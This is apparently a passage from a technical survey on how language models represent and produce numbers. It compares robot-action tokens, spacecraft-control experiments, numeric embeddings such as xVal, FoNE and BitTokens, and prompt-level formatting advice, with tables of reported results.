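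Robot models that generate commands as continuous values can need fewer runs of the large network than models that write commands as text. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a robot model with 552 billion parameters that produces 16 commands at a time. The large network runs once, and an added network then turns noise into commands in four steps. Writing 16 commands of seven numbers each, at four tokens per number, would take 448 tokens, and a standard language model has to run once for every token.

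Shorter codes also save time but do not guarantee better control. In *M²Tok*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained the same small language model with different action tokens. These included learned codes, which compress a stretch of movement into entries from a codebook. They did not test written numbers.

| Tokens | Time per prediction | Success on RoboTwin | Success on Simpler-Env |
|---|---|---|---|
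| One bin per number | 485 ms | 24% | 3% |
| FAST | 43 ms | 17% | 12% |
| VQ-VLA, a learned code | 81 ms | 45% | 21% |
| M²Tok, a learned code | 122 ms | 51% | 28% |

FAST was 11 times as fast as separate bins but did worse on one of the two benchmarks. If time grows in proportion to the number of tokens, writing three digits and a space instead of each bin would take nearly two seconds on this system. A robot could start on the first command while the model writes the rest, but the later commands would be based on an old image.

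### Is rounding what holds bins back?

Researchers disagree about why bins often do worse than continuous commands. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) attributes the problem to rounding, which it says degrades fine two-handed work. Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, tested this by attaching bin and continuous outputs to the same base model. The errors in predicted positions were similar across outputs and did not consistently predict which robot succeeded more often.

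Yi and colleagues blame choosing all the bins independently. Suppose a hand can pass a cup on the left or on the right. If each position along the path is chosen separately, the hand may start on the left, switch to the right and hit the cup, even though each position is reasonable by itself. On RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, robots succeeded in 27.1% of attempts with independently chosen bins and 38.8% with continuous commands computed in one pass. Favouring the bins that depend most on the current scene raised the success rate for bins to 49.2%. Choosing the bins over several rounds, so that each choice could depend on the others, raised it to 53.9%, about the same as the 52.7% for a continuous generator.

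A model that writes digits in order avoids this problem, because each number can depend on all the earlier ones. This may partly explain why VLA-0 did so much better than its simple format would suggest, but writing digits in order also makes it slow.

The study also found that neighbouring bins ended up with similar embeddings in the output layer, and that adding information about distance did not consistently help. A model can apparently learn from demonstrations which commands are close to each other, as it can for digits.

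### Steering a spacecraft

Some controllers need more digits than a robot arm does. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models as Space Systems Controllers*, Zucchelli, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to control simulated spacecraft. In one task, the prompt gave the craft's position and velocity to six decimal places, and the model wrote a thrust vector such as [0.035448, 0.018499, −0.112130]. A program applied the thrust briefly, calculated the new state and prompted the model again.

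The task was to move the craft to a higher, circular orbit within a single revolution. The researchers trained the language model on 1,600 of a conventional optimiser's successful trajectories. In 100 test runs, the model always reached the target, while the optimiser succeeded in 83. When they shifted the starting positions and velocities away from the training data, the model failed once and the optimiser 17 times.

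When the optimiser succeeded, however, it was much more accurate than the language model. In the runs with shifted starts, the model typically missed the target position by 0.0039 units on an orbit with a radius of 2 units, so writing seven digits did not make it accurate to seven digits. The optimiser failed partly because the researchers always started it from the same simple guess. The model could correct small mistakes in its thrust because every new prompt contained the craft's actual state.

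The other tasks gave less support for using written numbers. For landing, the models wrote 10 or 11 digits, but the errors were larger and the thrust went outside its limits more often towards the end. For a transfer to a point between the Earth and the Moon, the model wrote only a 1 or a 2 to choose the direction of thrust along each axis, so that experiment barely tested whether it could write precise values.

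### Unfamiliar ranges and units

In a simpler experiment, Zucchelli and colleagues tested starting points far outside the training data. The model had to bring an unstable weight on a spring to rest. The table shows the cost of its control divided by the lowest possible cost, so 1 is optimal.

| Starting points | 1 training trajectory | 3 trajectories | 30 trajectories | 3,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
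| Familiar | 12.17 | 1.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| About ten times as far out | 16.98 | 5.98 | 1.04 | 1.02 |

With 30 or more trajectories, the model handled the larger numbers almost perfectly, so fine-tuned models do not always fail outside their training range. But this task is unusually easy because the best force is a fixed linear function of the position and velocity. Multiplying both by ten also multiplies the force by ten, which only moves the decimal point. Most machines do not scale this way, and in the orbit task the model became less accurate as the starting points moved further from the training data.

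In VLA-0's format, if 1,000 represents the edge of the range, the model cannot correctly write a position beyond it. The meaning of each integer also depends entirely on the conversion program. If an engineer doubles the range from 2 to 4 metres without retraining the model, a distance of 100 steps becomes 40 centimetres instead of 20, and the prompt does not show the change.

None of these studies changed the units after training, such as by giving centimetres to a model trained on metres. General models make errors when they compare mixed units, so a change like this would probably cause errors too. An engineer can avoid the risk by converting every reading to the training units before it reaches the model, and by stopping the machine when a value falls outside the training range.

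## Encodings that give the model a number's value

When a number is written as digits, a model has to work out its size from the tokens. Researchers have designed encodings that supply more of this information directly. Some replace a number's digits with a single vector, while others keep the digits and add information about their size. The table shows what a model would receive for the trolley's position of 9.11 metres.

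| Encoding | Input for 9.11 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary single digits | 9 . 1 1 |
| xVal | One vector, multiplied by the value |
| FoNE | One vector, with a point on a circle for each digit |
| BitTokens | One vector, with a component for each bit of the number |
| Value-aware input | A vector computed from 9.11, then 9 . 1 1 |
| Triadic suffixes | 9 . 110p |
| TempoWave | 9 . 1 1 0 0, with a new vector for each digit |
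| Two-token decimals | s0i091 d100 |

### xVal: one vector scaled by the value

xVal, which Golkar and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same learned vector *v* for every number and multiplies it by the value *x*:

embedding(x) = x × v

The vector for 9.9 points in the same direction as the one for 9.11 but is slightly longer. To write a number, the model outputs a general number token, and an added output layer computes the value from the hidden state.

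In principle, this makes numbers easy to compare and add. The larger number has the longer vector, and 9.11v + 0.91v = 10.02v. But language models repeatedly rescale their vectors to a standard length, a step called normalisation. If a vector contained only x × v, normalisation would make the vectors for 9.11 and 9.9 identical.

The value can survive only in proportion to something else in the vector, such as information about the token's position. Suppose *v* has length 1 and the other information is a second vector of length 1 at right angles to it. After normalisation, the part of the vector that represents the number is

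x / √(1 + x²)

| Value | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 9.11 | 9.9 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After normalisation | 0.0995 | 0.707 | 0.981 | 0.9940 | 0.9949 | 0.99995 |

Large values end up close together just below 1. xVal therefore needs all its inputs to be between −5 and 5, according to Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings*. For a rail 20 metres long, dividing every position by 4 keeps the inputs in this range, so 9.11 and 9.9 become 2.28 and 2.48.

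This stops working when the same data contain very large and very small values. If another column holds 8,302,080, every value has to be divided by about 1.66 million. The trolley's positions then become 0.0000055 and 0.0000060, which the model can hardly tell apart. A logarithmic scale can fit both columns but puts numbers of similar size very close together. If it has to cover 29 powers of ten, each power gets at most about a third of a unit, and 9.11 and 9.12 are less than 0.0002 apart.

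### FoNE: a circle for each digit

FoNE, short for Fourier number embedding, dates from 2025. It places a number on several circles, each ten times as long as the next:

embedding(x) = [cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T)], for T = …, 100, 10, 1, 0.1, …

These circles resemble those researchers found inside ordinary language models, but here the designer supplies them. Dividing the angle on each circle by 36 degrees and dropping the decimals gives a digit. The table shows the angles for 9.11, a movement of 0.91 metres, and the new position.

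| Circle | 9.11 | 0.91 | 10.02 | Digit of 10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 100 | 32.8° | 3.3° | 36.1° | 1 |
| T = 10 | 328.0° | 32.8° | 0.7° | 0 |
| T = 1 | 39.6° | 327.6° | 7.2° | 0 |
| T = 0.1 | 36° | 36° | 72° | 2 |

Addition is easy because the angles add. On the circle for units, 328.0° + 32.8° = 360.8°, which is a full turn plus 0.8°. Each circle gives the right result by itself, so the model never has to carry. The encoding vector also has the same length for every number, so normalisation does not erase the value.

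Multiplication is much harder. The numbers 9.11 and 19.11 have the same positions on the circles for units, tenths and hundredths. Half of 9.11 is 4.555 and half of 19.11 is 9.555, so the units digit of the answer depends on the tens digit of the input. Kreitner and colleagues prove that, in general, each circle of a product depends on many circles of both inputs. The model has to recover the digits, multiply them in pairs, carry, and convert the result back into angles.

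They also tried encoding each number's logarithm. Since ln(xy) = ln x + ln y, multiplying numbers then means adding angles, but addition no longer follows a simple rule. They tried to give a model both encodings and let it choose between them, but these attempts failed.

### BitTokens: the computer's own format

Kreitner and colleagues' own encoding, BitTokens, returns to the binary numbers that the sensor's software used before serialisation. A standard computer format stores a number in 64 bits:

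value = (−1)ˢ × (1 + f) × 2^(E − 1023)

Here *s* is the sign, *E* the exponent and *f* a binary fraction. Since 9.11 = 1.13875 × 2³, *s* is 0, *E* is 1026 and *f* is 0.13875.

| Part | 9.11 | 9.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Exponent, 11 bits | 10000000010 | 10000000010 |
| Fraction, 52 bits | 0010001110… | 0011110011… |

Of two positive numbers, the larger has a 1 at the first bit where they differ. In 9.9 and 9.11, that is the fourth bit of the fraction, which is 1 for 9.9 and 0 for 9.11.

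BitTokens writes each bit as −1 or 1 in its own component of the vector, so normalisation leaves the pattern intact. To multiply, a model can add the exponents, multiply the two values of (1 + f) and combine the signs. To add, it first has to line up fractions with different exponents. Division would be hard, so the encoding also includes the bits of 1/x, which turns division by x into multiplication.

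The model writes a number by predicting all its bits at once. The training loss gives every bit the same weight, so it ignores how far the prediction is from the correct value, much as cross-entropy does for digits. If the correct answer is 7 (0111 in binary), the loss is higher for 8 (1000) than for 3 (0011), because 8 has four wrong bits and 3 has one. In the 64-bit format, a single wrong bit can turn 9.11 into 18.22, −9.11 or practically zero.

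### How the three compare

Kreitner and colleagues trained models with 117 million parameters from scratch on six number tasks and ordinary web text. The numbers were positive and negative, with up to 15 significant digits and magnitudes from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. The researchers put xVal's inputs on a logarithmic scale so it could cover this range. The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

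| Task | Three-digit tokens | Single digits | xVal | FoNE | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest or smallest in a list | 99.1 | 99.1 | 0.1 | 85.9 | 99.9 |
| Choosing the right interval | 99.3 | 99.2 | 32.4 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Sorting | 92.7 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 57.4 | 99.8 |
| Addition and subtraction | 92.6 | 96.2 | 0.2 | 76.7 | 97.7 |
| Multiplication | 29.0 | 78.4 | 3.0 | 16.4 | 97.8 |
| Division | 37.9 | 51.4 | 1.3 | 13.6 | 98.2 |

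The test puts xVal at a disadvantage, because xVal was never meant to reproduce 15 digits exactly. But the interval questions require only a letter as the answer, and xVal got just 32% of them right, compared with about 24% for guessing. Many of the numbers in these questions were close together, so xVal's input was apparently also too imprecise to tell them apart.

FoNE did almost perfectly on the intervals, so the model could evidently read the numbers. Its lower scores for sorting and finding the largest number suggest that the model was worse at writing them. Its 16.4% on multiplication, lower than the score for ordinary digits, fits the argument about circles.

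BitTokens did best on all six tasks, but its lead on multiplication and division depended on the training schedule, which gave the models in the table easier problems before harder ones. Kreitner and colleagues repeated the experiment without this ordering, using a score that roughly measures the share of the 15 digits that are right before the first error. BitTokens fell from 0.99 to 0.39 on multiplication and from 0.99 to 0.38 on division. Single digits did better under the same conditions, scoring 0.48 and 0.56. The binary format also mattered, since a base-10 version of BitTokens scored only 0.53 on multiplication, even with the schedule.

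Ordinary digits also did better than BitTokens on one calculation with several steps, finding the mean of a list. Separate models trained on this task scored 0.98 with three-digit tokens, 0.97 with single digits and 0.53 with BitTokens. A model that writes an answer in several tokens runs once per token and can continue the calculation as it writes, while a model using BitTokens has to produce the whole number at once. All the encodings did poorly on powers and standard deviations.

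The clearest benefit of using a single token per number is shorter sequences. An addition problem and its answer took about 49 tokens when each digit was a separate token, and eight with BitTokens. The ten-second electrocardiogram described earlier, with 12,000 readings, would shrink from 84,000 tokens to 24,000 if each reading took one token and each comma another. Kreitner and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on a sample of the same multiplication problems. It got 97.8% right with maximum reasoning, using 8,749 tokens per problem, and 14.2% with minimal reasoning. The small BitTokens model matched GPT-5's higher score with two tokens per answer, though it had trained on 30 million multiplications.

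Nobody has shown that these encodings work in a large general-purpose model. A program would first have to decide which strings in a text are quantities. If it encodes "version 9.11" as a value, the model receives a smaller number than it does for version 9.9, even though 9.11 is the later version. A value also does not show how many decimals the instrument recorded, so 9.9 and 9.90 become identical.

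### Adding size to ordinary digits

Dutulescu and colleagues avoid some of these problems by keeping the digits. They insert an extra token before each number, and a small network computes that token's vector from the number's value, so the model receives a vector for the full value of 9.11 before it reads the "9". When the model writes a number, it first estimates the number's vector from its hidden state and then writes the digits.

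They considered feeding the plain value into the network but found that this would be unstable for large numbers and insensitive to small differences between fractions, weaknesses that xVal shares. Their network instead reads the decimal digits, the sign, and the number of digits before and after the point.

Dutulescu and colleagues trained GPT-2 from scratch on most of the tasks in Number Cookbook, with inputs of up to seven digits. They compared their encoding with ordinary digits and with NumeroLogic, a text format in which the model writes a number's digit count before the number itself. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers.

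| Task | Ordinary digits | NumeroLogic | Digits with a value vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 68.7 | 63.3 | 72.4 |
| Addition | 66.0 | 53.3 | 68.2 |
| Multiplication | 24.5 | 54.5 | 36.7 |
| Division, answer as a fraction | 46.4 | 31.2 | 64.6 |
| Remainder after division | 7.6 | 0.0 | 5.1 |

The value vector helped most with multiplication and division, but the overall gain was under four percentage points. If the main obstacle had been a lack of information about size, supplying that information should have helped more. NumeroLogic did even better on multiplication without a numerical vector. The value vector also doubles the computation needed for training, because the model processes each example twice.

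*A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* proposes marking each group of three digits with its scale. The integer 8302080 becomes 8m 302k 080, where "m" stands for millions and "k" for thousands. After the decimal point, "p" marks thousandths and "pp" millionths, so 9.11 becomes 9 . 110p and 9.9 becomes 9 . 900p. It is then easy to see that 9.11 is smaller, because 110 is less than 900.

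The marks can be separate tokens, which adds only ten to the vocabulary, or part of the number tokens, which adds about 10,000. In the second version, every token has a fixed value, whatever its position. Filling each group with zeros again discards the difference between 9.9 and 9.90, although the proposal includes optional tokens to record it. No experiments have tested the proposal yet, so any benefit is still a prediction.

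### Why a better encoding can harm an existing model

Most people start with a model that has already learned to use its own tokens. In Number Cookbook, Yang and colleagues found that changes which help small models trained from scratch do not help such a model.

Besides the single-digit tokens described earlier, two number formats helped the small models. Padding numbers to the same length with leading zeros improved the addition of integers and decimals longer than those in training. Writing the digits in reverse order had a similar effect, and combining the two formats added little. Yang and colleagues conclude that both formats help mainly by lining up the digits. However, labelling each digit with its position reduced one small model's accuracy on nine-digit sums from 98% to 41%.

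Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with its usual tokens and number format, which raised its accuracy on sums of five- to eight-digit integers from 38% to 65%. When they also changed the tokeniser, reversed the digits or altered how the model tracks token positions, none of the modified versions did as well as the original model. They suggest that the changes disrupted what the model had already learned. This would make sense for the tokeniser, since a probe can already read exact values from the embeddings of Llama's three-digit tokens.

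The objection applies to the new encodings. BitTokens and the value vector improved models trained from scratch, so their results do not show how adding them to Llama would affect it. DriveCode added numerical vectors to an existing driving model, but only its numerical output helped.

### Forecasting with new digit vectors

Cao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Speaking Numbers to LLMs*, changed an existing model with 1.5 billion parameters, Qwen2.5. Their method, TempoWave, replaces the learned embeddings of the ten digits with fixed vectors built from *wavelets*, which are short waves that fade out on both sides. Each component of a digit's vector is the height of one wavelet at a point that depends on the digit:

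component = (1/√s) × ψ(d / 9s)

Here *d* is the digit, ψ is the shape of the wavelet and *s* is how far it is stretched. Using several shapes and widths gives each digit a distinctive pattern that normalisation does not erase.

This method encodes only digits, although Cao and colleagues describe it as an encoding for continuous values. Both 1s in 9.11 receive the same vector, so the model still has to infer from their positions that the first means tenths and the second hundredths. This is easier because every number has the same number of decimal places.

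They fine-tuned the model to forecast five kinds of time series from past readings and written context, such as dates, weather and statistics. The table shows the average absolute error. ChatTime is an earlier forecasting system based on a language model.

| Series | TempoWave | FoNE, same model | ChatTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian electricity demand | 0.274 | 0.305 | 0.305 |
| Bitcoin | 0.698 | 1.520 | 0.742 |
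| Melbourne solar power | 0.196 | 0.266 | 0.192 |
| Paris traffic | 0.121 | 0.250 | 0.128 |
| London household electricity | 0.110 | 0.138 | 0.125 |

TempoWave's error was lower than FoNE's on every series and lower than ChatTime's on four. On a measure that penalises large errors more heavily, ChatTime did better on the Paris and London series.

The main comparison lacks the most important control, the same Qwen model fine-tuned with its ordinary digits. Qwen2.5 already reads numbers one digit at a time, so it might have done as well without the wavelets. The written context certainly helped, because without it TempoWave's error on Paris traffic nearly doubled to 0.239, far above ChatTime's. The results show that a model of this size can learn to use new digit vectors, but not that it benefits from them.

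### Two tokens for each decimal

Xu and colleagues provide better evidence that new number tokens can help an existing model, in this case the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Of the two tokens that replace each number, the first contains the sign, the integer part and the first decimal, and the second contains the other three decimals:

9.1100 → s0i091 d100

−1.2345 → s1i012 d345

The "s0" means positive and "s1" negative. The method shortened the output by about 70%.

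The optimisation problems had two competing goals, such as low cost and low energy use, and each of the 20 solutions was a list of at least ten numbers. The table shows how many solutions met the problem's constraints and, in brackets, how well the whole set covered the best possible trade-offs. A score of 1 matches the reference solutions.

| Version | Quadratic problems | Ridge regression | Huber regression |
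|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decimals | No usable output | No usable output | No usable output |
| New tokens, random embeddings | 47% (0.41) | 52% (0.44) | 0% |
| New tokens, embeddings built from digits | 89% (0.73) | 69% (0.62) | 3% (0.03) |
| The same, with a distance penalty added in stages | 97% (0.98) | 98% (0.97) | 99% (0.97) |

The starting embeddings made a large difference. Xu and colleagues built each new token's vector from the model's existing vectors for digits, signs and the decimal point, then shifted it slightly according to the token's value, so the model could use what it had already learned about numbers. The model still rarely solved the Huber problems until they added the distance penalty. The full method also worked well with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

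The complete failure with ordinary decimals is surprising, because driving planners based on the same model family learned to write them. Output length may explain the difference, since the outputs here had 200 to 400 numbers and the planners' had 12. Xu and colleagues did not combine ordinary decimals with their distance penalty, so it is unclear how much of the final result required new tokens.

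This partly answers Yang and colleagues' objection. An existing model with 7 to 9 billion parameters can learn a new number encoding well if its embeddings start from familiar digits and training introduces the distance penalty gradually. But Xu and colleagues showed this on one specialised task, with 550,000 training examples for each type of problem, and the model had little earlier skill at it to lose. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, changed how a model performed arithmetic it could already partly do. Xu and colleagues did not test whether their model remained as good at ordinary arithmetic.

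### What a user can do without changing the model

Someone who only writes prompts cannot add an encoding, but can make the numbers easier to read and use a program for exact calculations. Researchers have tested some of this advice much more thoroughly than the rest.

| Change to the prompt or task | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Grouping long integers with commas | Direct tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with large gains in addition |
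| Giving all numbers the same length | Direct tests on small models trained from scratch |
| Rescaling to integers | Used in successful systems, but not compared with decimals |
| Stating the unit | Tested only together with other context |
| Using code for calculation | Direct test on optimisation problems, with a large gain |

Writing every number with **the same number of decimal places**, and a leading zero where necessary (09.90, 09.11 and 10.02), takes little effort and lines up the place values. The results in Number Cookbook support this, but its models were trained on padded numbers throughout. A general model may have had little training on leading zeros, so it is worth trying both padded and unpadded numbers on a few questions with known answers.

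**Rescaling to integers** removes the decimal point and can give all readings the same length. For a 20-metre rail, one could use

integer = 100 + 40 × position in metres, rounded

The positions 9.90, 9.11 and 10.02 become 496, 464 and 501. All three have three digits, so they line up under either common tokeniser. The rescaling reduces precision, because one step now represents 2.5 centimetres. Bao and colleagues used a similar scale for physical simulations, and VLA-0 writes robot commands as integers from 0 to 1,000. Neither study compared the integers with the original decimals, so we can't tell how much the rescaling contributed to their success.

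**Stating the unit** gives the model information that the digits do not contain. After the rescaling above, the model cannot interpret "464" without the formula. The evidence for converting all values to one unit first is stronger than the evidence for naming the unit.

**Code** is the best-supported method for exact calculation. On Xu and colleagues' quadratic problems, DeepSeek-V3 produced valid solutions 59% of the time when it answered directly and 86% when it wrote and ran optimisation programs. Its coverage score rose from 0.39 to 0.74, but the average time per problem grew from 26 seconds to nearly four minutes. A conventional solver scored up to 0.99 within half a second, so calling an existing solver would probably work better than having the model invent its own method.

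For sensor data, the program should read the values from the original file, so that the model does not have to copy them.
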